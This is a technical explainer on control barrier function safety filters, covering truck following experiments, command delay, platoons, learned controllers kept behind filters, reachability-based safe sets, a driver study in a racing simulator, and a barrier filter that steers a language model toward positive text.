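For the carriage on its rail, with α = 2 per second and ε = 40 seconds per metre, the filter allows a speed of at most 2h − 0.025 m/s. With the earlier drift of 0.05 m/s, the formula gives 40 × 0.05²/8 = 0.0125 m, and the carriage comes to rest 1.25 cm past the limit instead of 2.5 cm. The drawback is that the carriage stops 1.25 cm short of the limit when there is no drift.

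### More caution near the boundary

With a constant ε, the added braking term does not depend on the truck's distance from the leader. To guarantee h ≥ −4.4 m with δ = 4.5 m/s², ε would have to be about 0.09. At 16 m/s the term would then add 18 m/s² of braking, and the truck would settle about 310 m behind the leader.

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, let ε grow with the margin:

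ε(h) = ε₀e^(λh).

The added term makes the filter conservative near the boundary, where ε is small, and almost vanishes far inside the set. With ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4 per metre, the term lowers the highest permitted acceleration at a speed of 16 m/s by 3.2 m/s² at h = 0, 0.4 m/s² at h = 5 m and 0.06 m/s² at h = 10 m.

The guarantee changes only slightly. The lowest possible margin h* is now the solution of

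h* = −ε(h*)δ²/(4α),

which is −4.4 m for these values. The proof checks Nagumo's condition on the boundary of the larger set. It requires that ε never decrease as h grows, which holds for the exponential function.

The 2021 paper tested the idea in TruckSim, a detailed commercial truck simulator, using a recording of a car that braked at up to 8 m/s² from 15 m/s to a stop. The uncorrected controller avoided a crash but let h become negative, and h still became negative with a constant ε of 2.5. Lowering ε to a constant 1.5 prevented this, but the truck then kept such a large distance at constant speed that other drivers would probably have cut in. The tunable version kept h positive at a normal following distance.

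### Before and after on the real truck

In the 2022 experiments, Alan and colleagues drove the truck three times with each of nine settings. The last column of the table shows the increase in following distance over the nominal controller's 25 m target.

| ε₀ | λ (per m) | Guaranteed lowest h (m) | Lowest measured h (m) | Extra distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −40.5 | 22.1 | 25.4 |
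| 3 | 0 | −151.9 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 0 | −202.5 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 0 | −253.1 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.4 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.8 | −1.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | −7.0 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | −5.6 | −1.0 | 2.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | −7.6 | −0.9 | 3.1 |

The correction worked at five settings, which kept the truck inside the original safe set and added between 4.3 and 25.4 m of distance.

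The tunable version improved the guarantee far more than the measured results. A constant ε of 4 and the pair (0.8, 0.25) gave nearly the same lowest margin and the same distance, although the guarantee is −202.5 m for the constant and −7.0 m for the pair. The guarantee is also a poor predictor of which setting performs best, since the pair (0.5, 0.5) has the strongest guarantee of the nine settings and the worst measured result. Its larger λ relaxes the filter inside the set, where the truck begins its stop, and tightens it only after h becomes negative.

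The calculation also assumes unlimited braking. At h = −4.4 m and 16 m/s, the added term alone requires 18 m/s² of braking, while the researchers' other papers put the truck's limit at 4 to 6 m/s². The measured results are therefore better evidence of how this truck behaves than the guaranteed values.

Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, calculate how small ε may be before the brakes can no longer satisfy the condition. If the vehicle can brake at up to u_max, the condition has a solution only when

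ε ≥ |b|²/(a + |b|u_max).

Their method checks this inequality at many sample states before the vehicle drives and chooses ε₀ and λ to satisfy it. They simulated a follower that could brake at 6 m/s² behind a leader that braked at 4 m/s², with a constant disturbance of 1.2 m/s². An earlier hand-tuned version exceeded the acceleration and braking limits. The new version stayed within them and kept the shortest gap of the four versions compared.

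However, the published value of ε₀ fails the test. At the boundary, with both vehicles at a steady 15 m/s, the inequality requires an ε of at least 0.26, but the paper gives 0.0056. Unless this is a misprint, the filter would have no solution there. The method also checks only states with h ≥ 0, although the disturbance may push h below zero, where the added term is largest.

### A test track and a public motorway

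In a separate project, the Michigan group used a filter to save energy. In *Experimental Validation of a Safe Controller Integration Scheme for Connected Automated Trucks*, Alan, He and colleagues (2022) gave the same type of truck a cruise controller that plans the truck's speed around the hills ahead. Two car-following controllers, one using radar data and the other radio data, provided the safe accelerations. The filter passed on the smallest of the three controllers' acceleration commands.

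On a closed 3 km track, the truck followed a recorded vehicle that slowed and stopped several times, and later a real one that copied the recording. The researchers repeated each configuration eight to ten times. The gap never fell to zero, and the truck used 18% less energy than with the vehicle-following controller alone.

On Interstate 75, among ordinary traffic, the saving was 4.3%, and the trip took 583 seconds instead of 577. The filter switched to a following controller in three places, once for a car without a radio. The hill-planning controller alone had saved 3.6%. There is little reason for an added filter to increase the saving, so differences of this size probably come from variation between runs.

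These tests are weaker evidence of safety than the braking experiment. The researchers did not specify a required gap for the filter to enforce, and they chose following controllers that earlier tests had shown to be safe. A gap above zero shows only that the truck did not hit anything. The tests did reveal another source of error. The gap measured by radar and the gap calculated from satellite positions differed by up to 3.5 m, which is as large as the whole margin in the braking experiment. The filter handled this discrepancy by using the more cautious controller.

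### Late commands

The disturbance method does not take into account why the truck deviates from its command. If the cause is a known delay, a filter can use that knowledge.

Suppose each command to the carriage takes effect half a second late. With α = 2 per second and an approach at 0.5 m/s, the filter again begins to reduce the speed at p = 0.75 m, but the first reduced command takes effect at the limit, p = 1.0 m. During the next half second, the carriage carries out the commands the filter calculated on the approach and travels 12.5 cm past the limit. Every command satisfied the barrier condition for the state in which the filter calculated it.

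The filter can compensate for the delay by calculating each command for the state in which it will take effect. It predicts that state from the commands that are still pending. If the carriage has 0.30 m left and half a second of commands at 0.5 m/s is pending, it will have 0.05 m left when the next command takes effect. The filter therefore sends 0.1 m/s, and the carriage moves exactly as it would without a delay.

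Kiss and colleagues show the same effect in simulated cruise control. With prediction, the car's acceleration command was the same as without delay but shifted in time, and the safety margin changed as it would have without delay. When the filter assumed only half the true delay, the car violated its distance rule. Adding a margin for the prediction error prevented the violation.

A following vehicle also has to predict its leader, whose driver may do something new during the delay. If the leader starts to brake at 8 m/s² just after the truck's last calculation, half a second later it is 4 m/s slower and 1 m closer than expected. For the truck at 16 m/s, this lowers h by almost 4 m, which is more than the truck's whole margin. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) points out that earlier prediction methods had not dealt with surroundings that change independently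 of the command. Prediction cannot remove this uncertainty, so the designer has to add a margin for the worst the leader may do.

### Stepwise commands

Sampling has a similar effect. The truck's radio delivers new data ten times a second, and a leader braking at 8 m/s² slows by 0.8 m/s between messages. A digital controller holds each command until the next update, so the command is on average half an interval old. Holding it for 0.1 seconds therefore acts roughly like an extra delay of 0.05 seconds.

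Input-to-state safety can also cover delay if the designer treats the error in an outdated command as a disturbance. Suppose the correct command changes by at most 10 m/s² per second. A command held for 0.1 seconds is then wrong by at most 1 m/s². With δ = 1 m/s² and the truck's settings of ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, the margin cannot fall below about −0.9 m. A designer who wants to keep the original rule can add 0.9 m to the required gap.

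In *Experimental Implementation and Validation of Predictor-Based CACC for Vehicular Platoons*, Samii, de Haan and Bekiaris-Liberis (2025) tested prediction on two real vehicles with long actuation delays. Their formulas account for sampled measurements and held commands. The follower tracked its leader stably despite the delays. They judged the method by whether following was stable and did not test a barrier condition.

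### Settings that need no filter

An ordinary cruise controller may already satisfy the safety rule, in which case a filter would never intervene. Molnar, Orosz and Ames (2023), in *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control*, work out which settings have this property. Their controller has the same form as the truck's, with an added response to the leader's acceleration a_l:

u = A(κ(D − 5) − v) + B(v_l − v) + C·a_l.

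The gains A, B and C set how strongly the vehicle responds to the gap, the speed difference and the leader's acceleration. In their example κ is 0.6 per second, speeds stay below 15 m/s, and the controller aims for a gap of 5 m at standstill. They examine three rules, with T = 1/κ, or 1.67 seconds:

- Distance: D ≥ 1 m.
- Time headway: D ≥ 1 + Tv.
- Time to conflict: D ≥ 1 + T(v − v_l). If both vehicles keep their speeds, the gap will not shrink to 1 m within T seconds.

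For the headway rule, it is enough to check Nagumo's condition. At the boundary, κ(D − 1) equals v, so the first bracket of the controller is −4κ, or −2.4 m/s. Without the radio term the command is

u = −2.4A + B(v_l − v),

and the headway does not shrink below the limit if u ≤ 0.6(v_l − v). With B = 0.6 this holds for every non-negative A and at every speed. For other values of B, the first term has to make up the difference, which requires

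A ≥ 6.25·|0.6 − B|.

With A = 0.4 per second, B must lie between about 0.54 and 0.66. In a simulated emergency stop, the truck kept a safe headway with B = 0.6 but not with B = 0.3. Adding a barrier filter made the controller with B = 0.3 safe.

The leader's acceleration plays no part in this result because the headway rule does not contain the leader's speed. The time-to-conflict rule does, so its margin shrinks as soon as the leader brakes, before the gap has changed much. Molnar and colleagues prove a condition that covers this rule and the distance rule together. For B = 0.6 and the leader in their example, it works out at A ≥ 1.44(1 − C):

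| Response to leader's acceleration, C | Smallest A proved safe (per second) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 |

Without the radio signal, the vehicle must respond to the gap about twice as strongly as with C = 0.5, which makes it accelerate and brake harder in ordinary traffic.

A vehicle that satisfies the headway rule also satisfies the other two, as long as neither vehicle reverses. The larger values of A therefore matter only for a vehicle that starts closer than the headway rule allows.

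These results again assume unlimited braking. With A = 0.4 and B = 0.6, a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s, 26 m behind a stationary one, must brake at almost 10 m/s², which a heavy truck cannot do.

An earlier paper, He and Orosz's *Safety Guaranteed Connected Cruise Control* (2018), had included the limits. It presented the first safety charts, diagrams that show which combinations of settings are safe, and assumed that the follower could brake at 4 m/s² and the leader at 6 m/s². One combination, taken from a road experiment, used a gap of 5 m plus 1.7 seconds of travel and fell outside the safe region. When this combination was simulated with the leader braking at its limit from 30 m/s, the follower hit the leader. A gap of 10 m plus 2.5 seconds was safe, but other drivers tend to cut into a gap that long. Adding an early form of barrier filter to the first combination prevented the collision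 while keeping the shorter gap.

### Platoons

In a platoon, several vehicles follow each other closely, and each reacts to the one ahead. Engineers want the platoon to be string stable, meaning that speed fluctuations shrink from one vehicle to the next. Molnar and colleagues use the condition A ≥ 2((1 − C)κ − B) for their controller. With A = 0.4 and no radio signal, the safe setting B = 0.6 meets this condition, but the unsafe setting B = 0.3 does not. Samii and colleagues confirmed string stability for their two vehicles and, in simulation, for a longer platoon.

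Delay sets a lower limit on the gap, which *Parasitic actuation delay limits the minimum employable time headway* (2025) examines for connected vehicles. If two vehicles have the same speed v and the same brakes, a delay of τ seconds makes the follower travel vτ farther than the leader before stopping, as the response time does in RSS. The time headway must therefore be at least τ.

*Safe and Operationally Efficient Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Truck Platoons* (2025) simulates an emergency stop by four trucks driving 30 m apart at 25 m/s. The safety filter enforces a minimum headway of 0.6 seconds, which is 15 m at this speed. A truck at that minimum headway would lose the whole gap if its brakes responded 0.6 seconds later than those of the truck ahead.

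A vehicle that joins from behind can force a platoon out of its safe set. *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a test in which three miniature race cars drove in a platoon and a fourth approached the tail at high speed. The fourth car joined the platoon's shared safety filter shortly before it would have hit the last car. The filter let the gaps shrink below the required distance and then restored them, and the cars did not collide. A conventional predictive filter would have had no solution here. The cars ran their filter 100 times a second. On real roads, the rate would depend on how quickly the vehicles could solve the shared program and exchange data by radio.

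## Learned controllers behind a safety filter

The cruise controllers tested on the heavy truck have only a handful of gains, so engineers can calculate which settings are safe. They cannot do this for a neural network. Even a small one with three layers of 256 units has more than 130,000 adjustable weights, and nobody can work out from them what it will command in every situation. Such controllers have nevertheless been used on public roads. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes a November 2022 test that ran them on 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 in Nashville.

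A network's test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in conditions that differ from the test. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, trained ten driving policies (learned controllers) with a reward for safe behaviour. Without a filter, vehicles running these policies collided 0.05 times per kilometre on the simulated map used for training, and 0.59 times per kilometre on a map not used in training.

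A safety filter's proof holds for any requested command, so nobody has to verify the network. The proof still relies on the usual assumptions about h, the model, the actuators and the sensors. The guarantee does not cover how well the machine does its task, or any danger that h leaves out, such as a truck hitting a pedestrian when h accounts only for the gap to the vehicle ahead.

Learned controllers also need protection during training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries commands, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to increase that reward. It learns that a command is bad by trying it, which is unacceptable if the command causes a crash.

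### A truck that learns to save fuel

Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control*, put a barrier filter behind a learned cruise controller for a simulated truck weighing 5 to 10 tons. The filter's model has the same form as the adaptive cruise control model, with wheel torque as the command. It includes the truck's inertia but no engine or brake lag, so the wheels receive the commanded torque immediately. Such a lag helped push the real truck in the Michigan experiments past its limit, and these simulations do not test for it.

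The margin is h = z − z₀, where z is the gap and z₀ is the smallest permitted gap. It has relative degree two, so the researchers used a high-order barrier with constant rates. With u and v for the truck's acceleration and speed, and a_L and v_l for the leader's, it requires

u ≤ a_L + k₁h − k₂(v − v_l).

The filter uses k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 5, which correspond to decay rates of about 0.04 and 4.96 per second. It converts the limit into a torque and passes on the permitted torque closest to the one the network requests. The network also chooses the gear, which the filter does not check.

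These gains can demand far more braking than a truck can deliver. If the truck is closing at 10 m/s on a leader moving at constant speed and h is 100 m, the condition requires 30 m/s² of braking. The truck can then only brake as hard as possible, and the barrier theorem no longer applies. Hailemichael and colleagues therefore checked the gains in a separate simulation of an extreme case, with the heaviest load, the steepest descent, the highest speed and a leader braking at its limit. At each time step, the simulation calculates the response the barrier requires, limits it to what the engine and brakes can produce, and calculates the next h. The researchers accept the gains if h is positive at the end and otherwise try others.

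The chosen gains are safe mainly because they make the truck brake very early. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the truck must slow down once h is below 250 m. A companion study of the same type of truck used gains of 0.8 and 2, which would let a truck closing in at 20 m/s hold its speed until h fell to 50 m. If the truck could brake at only 3 m/s², it would need 67 m to lose that closing speed.

The check is weaker than a proof because it covers only one extreme case, and the researchers do not show that every other case is milder. As they describe it, the test also checks h only at the end of the run, so a run in which the two simulated vehicles overlapped and then separated would pass. A designer who reuses the method should require h to stay positive throughout the run.

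In training, the lead vehicle followed standard speed profiles for city and motorway driving, with random noise added. The starting gap and the truck's weight also varied, so that the network could not memorise a profile. The network was rewarded for saving fuel, following closely, changing torque smoothly and shifting gear rarely. It had no data on the engine's efficiency, so it had to learn from experience which gears saved fuel.

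With the filter, the truck never crashed during training and never came closer than z₀. For comparison, the researchers trained a second network without a filter, with a penalty of 1 for coming too close and 10 for a crash. This network took fewer unsafe actions as training went on, but the researchers do not report how many times it crashed in the process. They then tested both networks and a conventional feedback controller with a 9-ton truck on speed profiles not used in training.

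| Controller | Motorway: miles per gallon | Motorway: average gap (m) | City: miles per gallon | City: average gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 8.6 | 95 | 6.8 | 42 |
| Learned, with filter | 9.3 | 74 | 7.35 | 39 |
| Learned, with penalties | 9.31 | 73 | 7.38 | 38 |

The two learned controllers perform almost identically, so the fuel saving of about 8% comes from learning, and the filter barely reduces performance. The filter's benefit is in training, since the network trained without it had to crash to learn.

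### Later work on learned driving

In the companion study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for an Energy-Efficient Driver Assistance System*, Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues (2023) put the filter between a simulated human driver and the truck. A distracted driver, who reacted to the closing speed only when the gap was below 50 m, hit the vehicle ahead without the learned assistant and the filter but avoided it with them.

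The early braking wastes room, so the group later derived a less restrictive barrier from the truck's braking distance. In *Optimal control barrier functions for RL based safe powertrain control*, Hailemichael, Ayalew and Ivanco (2024) let the truck close in at speeds up to √(2ah), where a is its guaranteed braking, as long as it could stop within the gap even behind a stationary leader. With a = 2.27 m/s² and h = 100 m, that limit is 21 m/s. At the same h, the 2023 gains would let a truck hold a closing speed of only 4 m/s. The truck met the driver's acceleration requests better than with the older barrier and never came closer than 2 m to the leader.

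At higher speeds, the truck's safety depends on the leader also needing some distance to stop, and a stricter formula applies. It assumes that the leader brakes at no more than 2 m/s². A car in an emergency can brake about four times as hard, so the guarantee does not cover a truck following such a car at the limit of this set.

Two other studies compared learned controllers with and without a filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (2021), a cruise controller often broke its limits early in training without a filter, but never with one. The early violations were expected because the initial controller aimed for a headway outside the permitted range. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested a deliberately undertrained driving policy in four road scenarios, with five 30-second runs in each. Without the filter,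 the policy caused an average of 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions in the four scenarios, and with the filter it caused none.

### Computing the largest safe set

In all these cases, a person wrote down h and then had to check that the brakes could enforce it. Reachability analysis calculates a suitable function instead. It starts from a simple margin g(x), such as the present distance to the nearest obstacle, and asks how small this margin will become if the machine acts as well as it can from now on. The answer is the safety value V(x). For a machine that moves in steps, it satisfies

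V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(next state) }.

The value V(x) of a state x is the smaller of the current margin and the best value the machine can secure for the next step. States with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest safe set. From any state outside this set, the machine will fail no matter what it does.

For a robot joint moving towards its limit, V is the braking-distance margin. If the joint has 0.05 rad left but needs 0.1 rad to stop, g is 0.05 and V is −0.05. The hardest assumption behind a barrier filter is that every state inside the set has a command that satisfies the barrier condition. The value function satisfies this assumption because the best available command never lets V fall below its present value.

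Calculating V is difficult because it takes so much computation. The standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, calculates it on a grid of states. With 100 grid values for each quantity, a state of two quantities requires 10,000 points and a state of six requires a trillion. Current grid methods can handle up to about six quantities.

### A learned safe set for a racing car

A filter for a racing car at the limit of its grip needs many more inputs. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for Assetto Corsa, a detailed racing simulator, and treats the simulator's equations as unknown. The filter receives 133 numbers, including the car's speed, the slip of its tyres, the distances to the edges of the track, the curve ahead and the motion of the nearest opponent. The margin g is the distance to the edge of the track or to that opponent, whichever is smaller.

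The researchers trained a network to estimate Q(x, u), the safety value if the car carries out command u now and the best commands afterwards. V is the largest Q over all commands. They used reinforcement learning but replaced the usual sum of rewards with the smallest future margin. Training took over three weeks on one computer. A car that starts from rest seldom gets into danger, so a separate program drove it to high speed and then forced it into hazardous situations.

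A person drives, and 30 times a second the filter looks for the steering, throttle and brake command closest to the driver's that satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x),

where γ is at least 0 and below 1. This is the barrier condition for discrete steps, with γ = 1 − α. It needs no model of the car, because Q already contains the effect of the command.

If Q were exact, the car could never leave the largest safe set. But the network only estimates Q, having learned from the states visited in training. Where it overestimates V by 0.3 m, the filter may accept a state from which the car will end up 0.3 m off the track no matter how it is driven. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the learned function being valid. They did not verify that it is, and rely instead on the low failure rate they observed.

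The filter was not trained against the worst possible opponent, so even an exact value function would not guarantee safety against a hostile driver. A filter that allowed for such a driver would forbid overtaking, because a driver alongside can always swerve into the car.

Limiting the errors a network can make recovers part of the lost certainty. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) uses the fact that V can never exceed the current margin g. The program calculates g directly, and the network learns only a nonnegative amount to subtract from it. However badly the network performs, no state inside a detected obstacle can count as safe. The network can still subtract too little when a robot is heading for the obstacle too fast to stop. Derajić tested the approach on ground robots and drones, and extended the training method to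 machines with up to 13 state variables.

### Eighty-three drivers

Oh and colleagues tested the racing filter on 83 volunteers at a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The car was a BMW Z4 GT3 on the Silverstone circuit, with one slower Mazda to overtake. The researchers divided the participants into three groups with similar driving experience:

- 29 drove with the barrier filter.
- 29 drove with a last-resort filter, which used the same network but did nothing until V reached zero and then took over completely.
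- 25 drove without a filter.

Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with whatever their group received, then for another five without help. Before the second session, all participants heard that they might receive AI help. After each session, they rated their confidence, sense of control, smoothness and satisfaction on five-point scales.

Drivers with the barrier filter had almost no failures in the second session. They left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. They also had fewer collisions, but that difference was not statistically significant. The difference in failures between the two filters was not statistically significant either.

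The barrier filter intervened more of the time than the last-resort filter (30.3% against 19.7%), but its average change to the driver's command was smaller (0.184 against 0.305, on a scale where each control runs from −1 to 1). Its drivers reported significantly more control and a smoother drive than those with the last-resort filter, and they were more satisfied than either of the other groups. Drivers noticed and disliked the kind of chattering and abrupt switches that appeared in the pendulum tests as jumps in a torque curve.

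Oh and colleagues also conclude that the barrier filter does not reduce the driver's sense of control compared with driving alone, but the evidence for this is weaker. Unassisted drivers gave the highest average ratings for control and smoothness, and groups of 25 to 29 people may be too small to show a moderate difference. Lap times did not differ significantly. The researchers warn that drivers may come to rely on the filter.

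### Keeping a backup plan

At each step, a predictive filter searches for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the requested command and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as standstill. This avoids computing a safe set for every possible state. The machine carries out the first command, and the filter stores the rest. If the next search fails, the machine follows the stored plan, which the filter has already checked. Wabersich and colleagues present this as one of the three main ways to build a safety filter, alongside reachability and barrier functions. However, the machine has to solve a larger optimisation problem at every step, and the stored plan may be unsafe if the model used to compute it is inaccurate.

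A simpler variant always uses the same backup. Xu and colleagues combined it with a barrier condition for fully automated traffic. Their filter predicts what would happen if all vehicles braked to a standstill along their routes, and uses the smallest margin during this predicted stop as its barrier function. The robot arm that kept its distance from a person used the same idea. If the vehicles are safe now, braking will still be an acceptable command at the next step, so the filter always has at least one acceptable command available.

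They tested several filters on ten unsafe driving policies, in 60 one-minute simulations of a roundabout and an intersection with 16 and 12 vehicles.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which a safe stop was no longer assured | Switches to the backup per 1,000 vehicle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Best barrier filter that looks one step ahead | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – |
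| Backup without a barrier condition | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 |
| Barrier condition on the backup | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 |

Every collision with a one-step filter happened after its optimization problem had no solution within the vehicles' limits. A filter that only switches to the backup when a request fails the check was just as safe as the new one, but it switched vehicles to the backup about 20 times as often. The new filter took 12.6 milliseconds per step, well within the 100 available.

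The guarantee assumes that the vehicles move exactly as the model predicts and that all of them cooperate and exchange data without delay or loss. It covers only the instants at which the filter acts. In simulations based on recorded traffic of 1,264 human-driven vehicles at a roundabout, the filtered policies cut the median travel time by 14% compared with the human drivers, without a collision. The simulations did not test the policies in traffic alongside human drivers, because the guarantee does not extend to vehicles that share no data.

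### Where a filtered machine gets stuck

A safety filter can keep a machine safe but prevent it from completing its task. Suppose a small vehicle has to drive to a target on a flat floor and approaches from the east. A round pillar with a radius of 1 m is centred 3 m east of the target. The nominal controller sets the vehicle's velocity towards the target at 1 m/s for each metre remaining. At the pillar's east edge, 4 m from the target, it commands 4 m/s due west, into the pillar. The closest safe command is zero, so the vehicle stops there permanently.

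With this controller, a small disturbance is enough to free the vehicle. If it touches the pillar 0.1 m to one side, it slides outwards at 0.3 m/s and gets around. If the controller instead corrects north–south errors five times as strongly as east–west errors, the vehicle slides back at about 0.1 m/s to the point where it gets stuck. Without the pillar, both controllers reach the target from anywhere, so testing them without the filter would not reveal the problem.

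Control theorists call such a resting point an undesired equilibrium, and the Baxter arm got stuck at one against its virtual sphere. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists endless loops and motions that run off without bound as two further side effects. When an obstacle stands in open space, one resting point is unavoidable for geometric reasons. A designer can at best make it unstable, so that the machine leaves it at the slightest disturbance.

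Chen and colleagues train the controller with the filter in place. Their program simulates the filtered machine from many starting points and measures its distance from the target along the way and at the end. It then adjusts the controller's gains, the decay rate and the weights that define the "closest" command, and repeats the simulations. Each adjustment must leave a controller that would reach the target without the filter. In simulations with obstacles, this removed resting points that had trapped the machine. The method covers only linear machines with linear controllers, so it does not yet apply to neural networks.

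Xu and colleagues do train networks with the filter in the loop, but for a different reason. A network that always has a filter behind it may keep producing unsafe outputs, since the filter corrects them. It also learns little when the filter turns many different outputs into the same command. They therefore subtract a penalty proportional to each correction from the reward, which trains the network to produce outputs that the filter can pass unchanged.

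### A filter on a language model

Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, applied the barrier condition to a machine without position or speed. The state is the text written so far, and the command is the next token (a word or part of a word). Their aim was to make the language model Llama 3 write positive text. A second network, a sentiment classifier, scores the text as positive, neutral or negative, and h is the positive score minus the higher of the other two. The filter blocks every token that violates

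h(next) ≥ γh(now)

and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

The proof for discrete steps also applies here. If the opening has a positive h and an acceptable token exists at every step, h never becomes negative. But this h is a classifier's score rather than a physical quantity like a joint's angle, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the text's meaning is acceptable. Miyaoka and Inoue note that the classifier learned from complete texts and may score unfinished ones incorrectly.

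They tested the filter on 50 five-token openings that tended to lead to non-positive text. Another language model rated the results for positivity from 0 to 1. The average rating was 0.24 without the filter, between 0.35 and 0.39 for values of γ from 0 to 0.8, and 0.66 for γ = 1, the strictest setting, which never allows the score to fall. At that setting, one text began by agreeing with someone "on almost every point" and ended in a string of hashtags, including "#lovely", "#fun" and "#eaa".
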